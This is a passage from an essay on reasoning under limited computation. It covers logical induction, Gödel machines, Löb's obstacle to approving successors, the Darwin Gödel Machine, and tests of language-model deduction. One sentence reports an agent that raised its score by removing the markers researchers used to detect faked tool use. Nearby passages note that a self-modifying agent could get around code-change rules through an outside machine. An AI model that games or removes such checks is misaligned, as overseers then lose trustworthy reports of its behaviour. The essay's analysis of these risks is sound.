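The condition that the proportion settles down is necessary. Imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences, and so on, where every sentence in a block states that the same distant digit of π is even, and each block uses a different digit. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But if the fourth block is true and the fifth false, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true and at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. The agent's credences look far too low after the fourth block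 and far too high after the fifth, although it has made no mistake.

Calibration is a weak demand on its own, because an agent can cheat by giving 0.8 to some sentences it is sure are true, to offset others it has overrated. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. If a polynomial-time rule picks out infinitely many of the sentences, and the average difference between their truth values and the probabilities the inductor assigns them converges, it converges to zero. The cheating agent would fail this test if such a rule separated the sentences it was sure of from the others.

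The inductor even makes reasonable guesses about which programs will stop, a question that Turing proved no program can always answer. Given a list of programs that never stop, it may never become certain that they run forever. But it learns to assign a probability near zero to the nth program stopping within any number of steps computable from n, such as 2^n.

### Is the criterion a useful standard?

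These theorems and the criterion itself concern only long-run behavior. If you change a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues mention setting every price to zero on day 23, but you could also replace the first million days of prices with nonsense. So no finite record can show whether an agent meets the criterion, which is a serious weakness for an owner who needs an answer by nightfall.

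A better algorithm wouldn't completely solve the problem. Suppose that for each theorem and each price below £1, such as 99p, someone could compute a deadline after which a given logical inductor's price for the theorem would always stay above that level. They could then take any sentence and search for a proof of it, checking at the same time whether its price had missed a deadline. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and the price of any other sentence would settle below £1 and so eventually miss a deadline. This would decide whether any given sentence follows from the axioms, which Church and Turing proved impossible. So no logical inductor for ordinary arithmetic has computable deadlines for all theorems.

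Defenders can reply that the criterion judges a method of learning, not any particular guess. The known algorithm also satisfies a finite guarantee that the criterion doesn't require. The combined trader can't gain more than £1, and its other members can't lose more than £2 between them, so any one member's share of the winnings is less than £3. The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of £5, can therefore never be more than 3 × 2^15 pounds ahead, or £98,304. But a trader making 50p a day would take more than 190,000 days to reach that limit. The limit doubles with each place further down the list, and a trader with any sophistication would be a very long way down.

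The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test a set of prices, it works through every combination of truth values for the sentences involved, as in Cherniak's truth table, and it may have to test a huge number of sets. Its owner couldn't direct it to concentrate on a particular sentence, such as p10, whereas Cherniak's standard requires agents to make the inferences that seem useful to them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs, and no upper limit on what a reasoner could achieve with a given amount of computation.

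Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is impractical. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and favours the simple ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. Logical induction may be useful in a similar way, though the comparison shows only that an impractical theory can be useful.

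A stranger objection is that an agent can be right about everything and still fail the criterion, because exploitation is judged by what the deductive process has settled so far. Suppose every lamp in an endless row is off, but the process releases "lamp n is off" only on day 2n. An agent somehow knows the truth from the start and prices every ticket on "lamp n is on" at zero. Each day a trader takes one free ticket on the next lamp. By day 100 the process has settled only the first fifty lamps, so in some plausible world the next fifty are on and the trader's tickets are worth £50. Because this figure grows without limit and the trader risks nothing, the trader counts as exploiting the agent, although it will never collect any money.

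One reply is to require a method that works whatever the deductive process releases. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does, because it takes the process as an input. The agent with the lamps doesn't, because it would be just as certain if the process began to report that they were on. On this view, the agent was lucky and should fail. Another reply is that if the agent worked out the truth by reasoning, the process should include that reasoning and release the results earlier. Both replies make sense if the aim is to judge how well an agent learns, but someone who only wanted to know which lamps were on would still do better to ask the agent that failed.

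The criterion also allows agents to disagree. Listing the traders in a different order gives a different logical inductor, and two inductors may have quite different credences in the same conjecture for a long time. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion from another model of fair bets on unproved mathematics. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger had predicted that people would publish "semi-rigorous" proofs, which establish a result only with high probability because a complete proof would be too expensive. MacFie points out that these probabilities would be partly subjective, so readers would have to consider whose probability they were being given, whereas they can accept a Lean proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

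An examiner can adapt the criterion to a finite test by fixing a number of questions and a list of betting strategies, then measuring how much any of the strategies would have won. Another option is to score the agent's guesses directly. Suppose the examiner chooses 1,000 decimal digits of π that the agent has no time to compute, of which 100 turn out to be 7s. An agent that assigns each digit a probability of 0.1 of being a 7 gets a total Brier score of 90, where lower is better. An agent that always says 0 scores 100, and one that always says 0.5 scores 250. A good score here doesn't guarantee good guesses about floods, but unlike the criterion, this test can expose a bad guesser in a finite time.

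### Judging choices instead of prices

An agent with good credences still has to choose, so Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same approach directly to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. The list might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time.

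The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- **It doesn't overestimate.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **It gives every hypothesis a fair trial.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

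A choice involving the digits of π shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a reward equal to a new, distant binary digit of π or a fixed sum, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Because it always delivers what it promises, the agent can't reject it forever, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the fixed sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they average 0.5, so this hypothesis delivers more than it promises, as does any that promises slightly less than 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.5 or the fixed sum, whichever is higher. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking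 the fixed sum nearly every time it is above 0.5 and the digit nearly every time it is below.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe an algorithm that holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. So that none is permanently excluded, the algorithm gives each a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the amount given to all hypotheses together in a round shrinks towards zero.

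This takes much less computation than the algorithm for logical induction. If all the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The same limit is enough only in trivial cases.

The theory also handles choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns from experience that the second option pays nothing when taken, and settles on the first without ever having to work out what it would have received by choosing differently.

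Judging choices has disadvantages too. The conditions don't require the agent's beliefs to be coherent, and when the paper appeared, it was an open question whether the conditions could be strengthened to imply coherence like a logical inductor's. They apply only to the immediate reward, so an agent could meet them while ignoring how its current choice affects its later options. Like the logical induction criterion, they also allow any finite number of mistakes.

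Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. This standard does not rely on the long run, and it takes account of deadlines, since a program gets no credit for a right answer that comes too late. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it shifts the problem from the agent to its designer, who has to find the best program, which is usually hard. Their own agents are easy to construct but guarantee good behaviour only in the limit. They argue that no theory could determine how best to spend ten hours of computing time on any given problem, or what odds to accept from a colleague on a particular conjecture.

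## Does an agent that redesigns itself need a stricter standard?

Some programs can read and rewrite their own code, so they can take over part of their designer's work. People can improve their habits of thought, but they can't replace the rules they reason by.

A program that redesigns itself has to judge each proposed change with its current reasoning. Suppose it approves a new version that runs faster but affirms the consequent. That version will use the fallacy to judge the next change, and so may approve faults that the old version would have caught. The fallacy may pass to every later version, which makes it more serious than an ordinary mistake that spoils one prediction.

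### The Gödel machine

The strictest safeguard is to let a program change itself only after it has proved that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for such a program.

One part of the machine deals with the outside world and may use any ordinary learning method. In parallel, another part searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing with the present code. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own code and a utility function, which measures success and penalizes computing time. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may overwrite the utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one, so the machine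 can't raise its utility just by changing how success is measured.

Schmidhuber proves that any change made in this way is the best available, in a limited sense. The alternative to switching is to keep the present code and continue the search, which includes adopting any better replacement the search might find later. If waiting for such a replacement were better, the machine could not have proved that it should switch now. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true, since consistent axioms can still prove falsehoods.

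Some changes are easy to justify. Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and work out the route later.

Most proofs would take far longer to find. The initial searcher tries all short proof-writing programs in turn, giving each a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with its length. This is slower than running the right program alone by a constant factor, which can be enormous. With 64 possible instructions, a proof-writing program ten instructions long gets 1/64^10 of the time. If it needed a thousand steps to write its proof, a computer running a billion steps a second could take about 36,000 years to find it. The machine can speed up its searcher only after finding a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

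### Smullyan's reasoners

Even with a faster search, the optimality theorem would depend on the axioms being consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot be used to prove their own consistency.

The logician Raymond Smullyan explained this result with puzzles about people. Smullyan (1987), in *Forever Undecided*, imagines an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A visitor knows this, and is an unusually good reasoner. Sooner or later she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. She also knows what she believes, and knows that she reasons in this way. A native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If she is sure that she will always be consistent, she can argue as follows:

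1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight. But I will also know that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent.
2. I will never be inconsistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
3. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.

The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, and she knows that she believes it. Her belief makes his statement false, so she also concludes that he is a knave. She reached this contradiction because she was certain that she would never be inconsistent.

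Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly if arithmetic cannot prove it. Smullyan adds that even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked a related question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls deceptively simple. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, led to a more general theorem. **For any sentence C, if a formal system T includes ordinary arithmetic and proves "if T proves C, then C is true", then T proves C.** So T can prove that its proofs of C are reliable only if it can prove C itself.

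A different native shows why. He says, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cellar is flooded." This time the visitor trusts her own judgement about cellars, and believes that if she ever concludes the cellar is flooded, it is. She argues:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also know that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cellar is flooded.
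2. If I conclude that, it is true.
3. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cellar is flooded.
4. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.

She now believes that he is a knight, and therefore that the cellar is flooded, although nobody has looked. The same argument works for "the cellar is dry". A visitor who trusted all her future conclusions in this way could end up believing anything.

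### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for programs that design their own successors. Suppose a program controls a sluice gate on the river, and may open it only after proving in a system T that opening it at that moment is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster version, which follows the same rule and uses the same T. To approve the handover, it has to prove that the new version will never open the gate when this is unsafe. The natural argument has three steps:

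1. The new version opens the gate only if it has found a proof in T that doing so is safe.
2. If T proves that an opening is safe, it is safe.
3. So whenever the new version opens the gate, it is safe.

The old program can establish the first step by reading the new version's code. But by Löb's theorem, T proves the second step for a particular opening only if T already proves that this opening is safe. The old program would therefore have to check every future opening itself, which defeats the purpose of a faster successor. Its designers also can't give it a system that includes a general statement that its own proofs are reliable, because the program could then prove that every opening is safe, including one during a flood.

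So the program acts on every proof it finds in T, but cannot approve a successor that would do the same. The Gödel machine has this difficulty whenever the benefit of a change depends on proofs that the new version has not yet found. Schmidhuber responds to the worry that later changes might be destructive by saying that the machine makes a change only if it is provably useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. This requirement makes the approved changes safer, but Löb's theorem suggests that the machine may approve very few.

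Approving a successor that reasons in the same way is an ordinary task for a self-improving program, so the obstacle can arise in normal use. Some critics doubt that it matters in practice, because engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs even though no method can do so for every program. But the theorems that rule out a general method, unlike this obstacle, depend on contrived cases.

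### Repairs and what they give up

One repair gives each successor a weaker system. Let T1 be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T2 be T1 with the same axiom about T1, and so on. A program that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. But the hundredth successor uses only T and cannot approve another. Each successor can also prove less than the program that approved it.

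Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an infinite series of systems. Each system accepts the next one's proofs if its own number in the series does not encode a proof that set theory is inconsistent. A program can easily check any particular number, and if set theory is consistent, every number passes. But if every number passed, the program could show that its own proofs were reliable, which would lead to a contradiction. It therefore concludes that some number fails, which would mean that set theory is inconsistent, and almost no mathematician believes that.

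Another of their systems contains an unknown whole number k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, if k is above zero. People outside the system can assume k is as large as they like, but it is unclear what k would mean to the agent.

Another approach sets separate rules for outside actions and for changes to the agent's own code. Before an outside action, the agent must prove that the action leads to the goal. Before changing its code, it must prove only that the new version will keep both rules. This avoids the obstacle, but it assumes a clear boundary between the agent and the world. An agent could get around the rule for code changes by building an outside machine that alters its code.

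Others would change the underlying logic. Ahrenbach (2024) finds that most standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that reason about themselves, but that some logics combining the two avoid the problem. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that a purely formal system of symbols is a poor model of how agents in the world reason, and that correcting the model removes the obstacle. The criticism of the model may well be true of people, but a program that stopped relying on formal proof would need some other reason to trust its successor.

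*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for that reason in probability, since Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper asks when an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility would not want to modify itself. In its simplest theorem, an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the new version's behaviour from the start. But no realistic agent can plan everything in advance, and a successor is most useful when it finds answers that its predecessor couldn't.

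Demski and colleagues also prove a theorem about an agent that considers one situation at a time, but this theorem needs stronger assumptions. One of them rules out failures of coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and loses its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it should press red this time too, although pressing green both times would pay more. The theorem also assumes that the agent never underestimates how good its future choice will be, even before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present their results as sketches. Even a complete version would show only that an agent has no reason to change. That might preserve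 a safety rule, but it would not help an agent that needs to improve.

### Trusting future credences

A logical inductor, whose credences no fast betting strategy can exploit without limit, trusts itself in a way that Löb's theorem allows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, its credence in a sentence matches the credence it expects to have after more computation. Roughly speaking, they also prove that, on the supposition that its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.9, its present credence in that sentence is at least about 0.9. It therefore treats its later self as better informed but fallible, whereas Smullyan's visitor treated hers as infallible.

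The inductor handles consistency much as it handles programs that never stop. By day n, it is nearly certain that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to, say, 2^n symbols long, but it never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length.

Like the criterion itself, this self-trust holds only in the long run, so on any particular day the inductor may distrust its later credences for no good reason. The later self is also the same algorithm with more computing time, so the theorem doesn't cover a redesigned program. It doesn't cover decisions either. Demski and colleagues would like to base choices on commitments that the agent would have made before it learned anything, but a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost arbitrary.

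### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models made it practical to test whether changes help instead of proving that they do. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but judged each new version by its score on programming tasks. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes will help. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to be useful but then confuse the language model that uses it.

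The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats three steps.

1. **Choose a parent.** The system favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Make a change.** The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
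3. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In each experiment the system produced 80 new agents. The first two rows below give the main results, and the others show how well the improvements carried over to other models and tasks:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
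| SWE-bench (changes to existing Python software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

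These results are from 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones used, but the improvements were real. The agents learned to edit a few lines at a time instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them. Schmidhuber had suggested that if nobody can prove a change useful, people can't make much use of it either. That now looks too pessimistic, because the agents improved through changes that nobody had proved would help.

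The experiment also shows that test scores can mislead. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier for it. Picking the highest scorer out of dozens of agents partly rewards luck. In a separate trial, the team tried to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the team used to detect this.

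The system could redesign only part of itself. Its language model and its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. Later systems have changed some of this. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that test scores and the potential for further improvement often don't match. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system guides the search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents, another system from 2026, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in several fields. Being able to edit that procedure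 also gives errors more ways to affect later versions.

### Proof or tests?

A proof covers every case that the axioms describe, including those nobody has thought of. But if the sluice program's axioms are wrong about how fast the river rises, the program may prove that a dangerous opening is safe. Tests can reveal such a mistake, but only in the cases that someone tries. A new version that fails in one case out of a thousand has an 82% chance of passing 200 randomly chosen tests. If it fails only in floods and no test includes a flood, it will pass them all.

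An agent that redesigns itself needs a stricter standard, but mainly for changes to the parts that judge later changes. The proof checker Lean is a useful model, since only changes to its small kernel need extreme care. Even the proof that the con-leche kernel is reliable assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

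Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that self-improving agents include a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. This seems sensible, but the task would be harder than that of Lean's kernel, because a valid proof step has an exact definition and a safe change to an agent does not. The fixed part would probably have to rely on tests as well, and an agent that kept looking for higher scores might find gaps in those tests.

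### Do people face the same limit?

Schmidhuber asks whether people are probabilistic Gödel machines, and answers that nobody knows. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to people, since nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs. A real visitor to the island would probably dismiss what the native said.

Being human does not exempt a reasoner from the theorem, though. Smullyan stresses that people can prove arithmetic is consistent, but the proof needs methods that go beyond arithmetic, and someone could doubt those too. He also considers a consistent reasoner who knows that Löb's theorem applies to her and is never wrong about what she believes. She can never decide whether she is consistent.

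In practice, people's trust in their later judgement comes in degrees, much as a logical inductor's does. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this as a rule of rationality: on the supposition that you will later have a credence of 0.9 in something, your credence in it now should be 0.9. Under this rule, if the owner of the cellar is sure that an hour's thought would leave them 90% confident of a flood, they should be 90% confident already.

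The rule has exceptions, such as when an owner plans to spend the hour drinking in the pub. But that owner will be sober by morning and can then reconsider. A program that has overwritten its reasoning can't count on recovering it. That is a good reason to keep the old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

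## How do current AI systems compare with people?

Self-improving agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine are built on language models, so their reliability depends largely on how well those models reason. One way to test this is to give models the kinds of puzzle psychologists have given people since the 1960s. On simple deduction, the best models now do far better than most people, though such comparisons can mislead in several ways.

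### Syllogisms

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, ranged from Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 to versions of Meta's Llama 3 small enough to run on a phone. The researchers wrote 40 arguments and made three more versions of each: one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. The models had to say whether each conclusion followed.

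The AI models tested were right 81.7% of the time on average. Six models scored above 95%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 99.6%. The smallest Llama model scored 51.9%, little better than a coin toss. The people in Evans and colleagues' 1983 experiments were right about 66% of the time, weighting the four types of argument equally.

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias by comparing models' accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree with their accuracy on problems where the two conflict. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points across all 14, but it was below 2 points for the four most accurate models and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

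The larger belief-bias gaps are partly an artefact of the mix of problems. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about made-up things such as "blargs" as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree were invalid arguments, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored the content. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Some of the bias is probably real, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a gap of 12.5 points without strongly favouring either answer.

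The study also concludes that the best models are poor at judging plausibility, but it bases this on their answers about validity, which the researchers re-marked as if they were about believability. The models were never asked to judge plausibility. The best ones scored about 52% on this measure, and a perfect logician would have scored 51%.

### Where the bias comes from

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show belief bias, both in syllogisms and in Wason's selection task. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the cause inside ten open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They built 1,280 syllogisms by combining all 64 pairs of premises with ten sets of words, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and writing two versions of each combination,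 one with a true conclusion and one with a false conclusion.

The models judged validity either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table gives the percentage of arguments that two of the models accepted on a held-back part of the set, next to the results from 1983. The last row gives the average effect of a believable conclusion, in percentage points:

| Conclusion | People, 1983 | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
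|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 89% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 56% | 61% | 93% | 93% |
| Invalid but believable | 71% | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Belief bias | 47 | 35 | 10 | 1 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, its errors followed the human pattern of belief bias, although it was much better than people at rejecting bad arguments for true conclusions. Most of the bias disappeared when the model wrote out its steps. People also show more belief bias when they have to hurry.

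Before a model produces a word, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues used these in three steps:

1. They averaged a model's activations when it judged arguments valid, and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid. The result is a direction that stands for validity.
2. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model judged true or false.
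3. They measured how similar the two directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

The similarity was about 0.5 to 0.6 for the two models in the table. Validity was much less similar to two other distinctions, including whether an instruction was harmful, with figures between −0.17 and 0.13.

The overlap also affects the models' answers. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations often reversed its judgment of whether an argument was valid. Pushing Qwen2.5-32B's activations away from plausibility reduced its bias from 35 points to 7 and hardly changed its accuracy.

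The overlap between the directions for validity and truth is good evidence that these models partly confuse the two, but it can't fully explain the bias, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias without making the directions any less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training data, since most valid arguments that people write down have true premises and therefore true conclusions, but they haven't tested this.

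### Do better models make more human mistakes?

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites unpublished data in which 60% of people said yes. It doesn't follow, because John might have a queen and another player a jack, while Sally also has a king.

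According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and the second as a clue. Sally's king fits the first answer, so they discard the other too soon. Richardson and colleagues used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a particular fallacy. They presented the problems as unfamiliar stories, such as an alchemist's notes on magical substances, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. The most advanced models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were from early 2025.

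The models gave logically correct answers 41% of the time on average, ranging from 19% to 92%. The researchers ranked the models' general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The wrong answers of higher-ranked models tended to match the predicted fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.36.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Higher-ranked models were no more or less accurate on these problems than lower-ranked ones. If a larger share of their mistakes were fallacies, we would expect them to commit more fallacies overall, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant evidence of that. A correlation of 0.36 also means ability accounts for only about 13% of the variation between models. Nobody gave the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" here means predicted by one theory of how people reason.

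The same study found that the order of the premises affects models' answers, as it does people's, even though it makes no difference to validity. When the researchers reversed the premises, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and about two thirds of GPT-4.5's turned into correct answers. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt even if the order had stayed the same.

Later studies disagree about how closely the models' errors resemble human ones. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a version of the selection task. Like people, the models did better when the rule concerned what someone must do, and they made errors resembling the human habit of choosing the cards that the rule mentions. *DERELAB* (2026) examines conclusions that new information can overturn, such as concluding that a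 bird can fly before learning that it is a penguin. It reports a significant bias towards existing beliefs in 17 of 19 model-task combinations, and that extended reasoning suppresses this bias in a model that offers it.

However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested a wider range of psychological biases with 30 items, found that models mostly deviated in the opposite direction from people. The main exception was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The paper also compared two versions of a model in each of four families, and the version trained to reason at length was always at least as biased as the ordinary one. Extended reasoning clearly helps models with syllogisms, but it may not reduce other biases.

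### The best answer and the dependable one

The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 showed what models can do at their best. In mathematics one success is enough, because a proof checker can reject the failed attempts. Most everyday questions have no such check, so the person asking needs the first answer to be right.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of reliability in 18 models, including the leading public models of November 2026. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each model. From these they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly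 on four attempts each, which means sixteen correct answers in a row:

| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models average 85.8% in the last column. Each solved at least one question in essentially every family, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

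Some drop from the single-try score is inevitable when one wrong answer out of sixteen fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would give it sixteen correct answers for only about 70% of families. It managed 92.4% because it made most of its mistakes on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Consistent mistakes are less of a problem than random ones, because a user who finds one of these questions knows to avoid it. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

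The test shows very little about deduction, since only two of its 136 families, or eight questions, test it. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Models almost always solved the original deduction questions, whereas people were less accurate in this category than in any other. Letting the models reason longer raised the share of deduction families they reliably solved by about 30 percentage points on average, more than for any other category, though an average over only two families is imprecise.

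One type of error does resemble a failure of deduction. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of working from the question as written. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition. This is much like belief bias in people.

### Do models agree with themselves?

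Researchers can also look for contradictions between a model's answers, sometimes without knowing which answer is right. If B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B", so an agent that accepts one of these inferences and rejects the other is wrong about one of them.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) used pairs like this to test models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-4. The models tended to accept that if lying in court is not permitted, it is not obligatory either, but they often rejected the equivalent step from "obligatory" to "permitted". This was partly because of the wording. In one problem, the models had to judge whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because a duty is not a choice. That is a sensible reading of "can choose to",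 and many people would probably share it.

GPT-4o's errors with negation are harder to excuse. In problems with two premises, it did well on modus ponens but worse on modus tollens, which people also find harder. It did worst on the fallacy of denying the antecedent, as in "first-year students must submit assignments; Mia is not a first-year student; so Mia need not submit assignments".

In the syllogism study, Poddar and colleagues checked whether a model gave the same verdict on all four versions of an argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99% of the arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B for 52%. Accurate models were usually consistent, but a model can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it rejects nearly every argument. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent for 75% of the arguments but right only 59% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was consistent for 72% and right 89% of the time.

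Changes unrelated to logic can also affect a model's answers. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models 2,365 school science questions in 32 formats, which differed in wording, order of options and number of worked examples. It concludes that even accurate models can be unstable across formats, so a score from a single format may reflect the format as much as the model.

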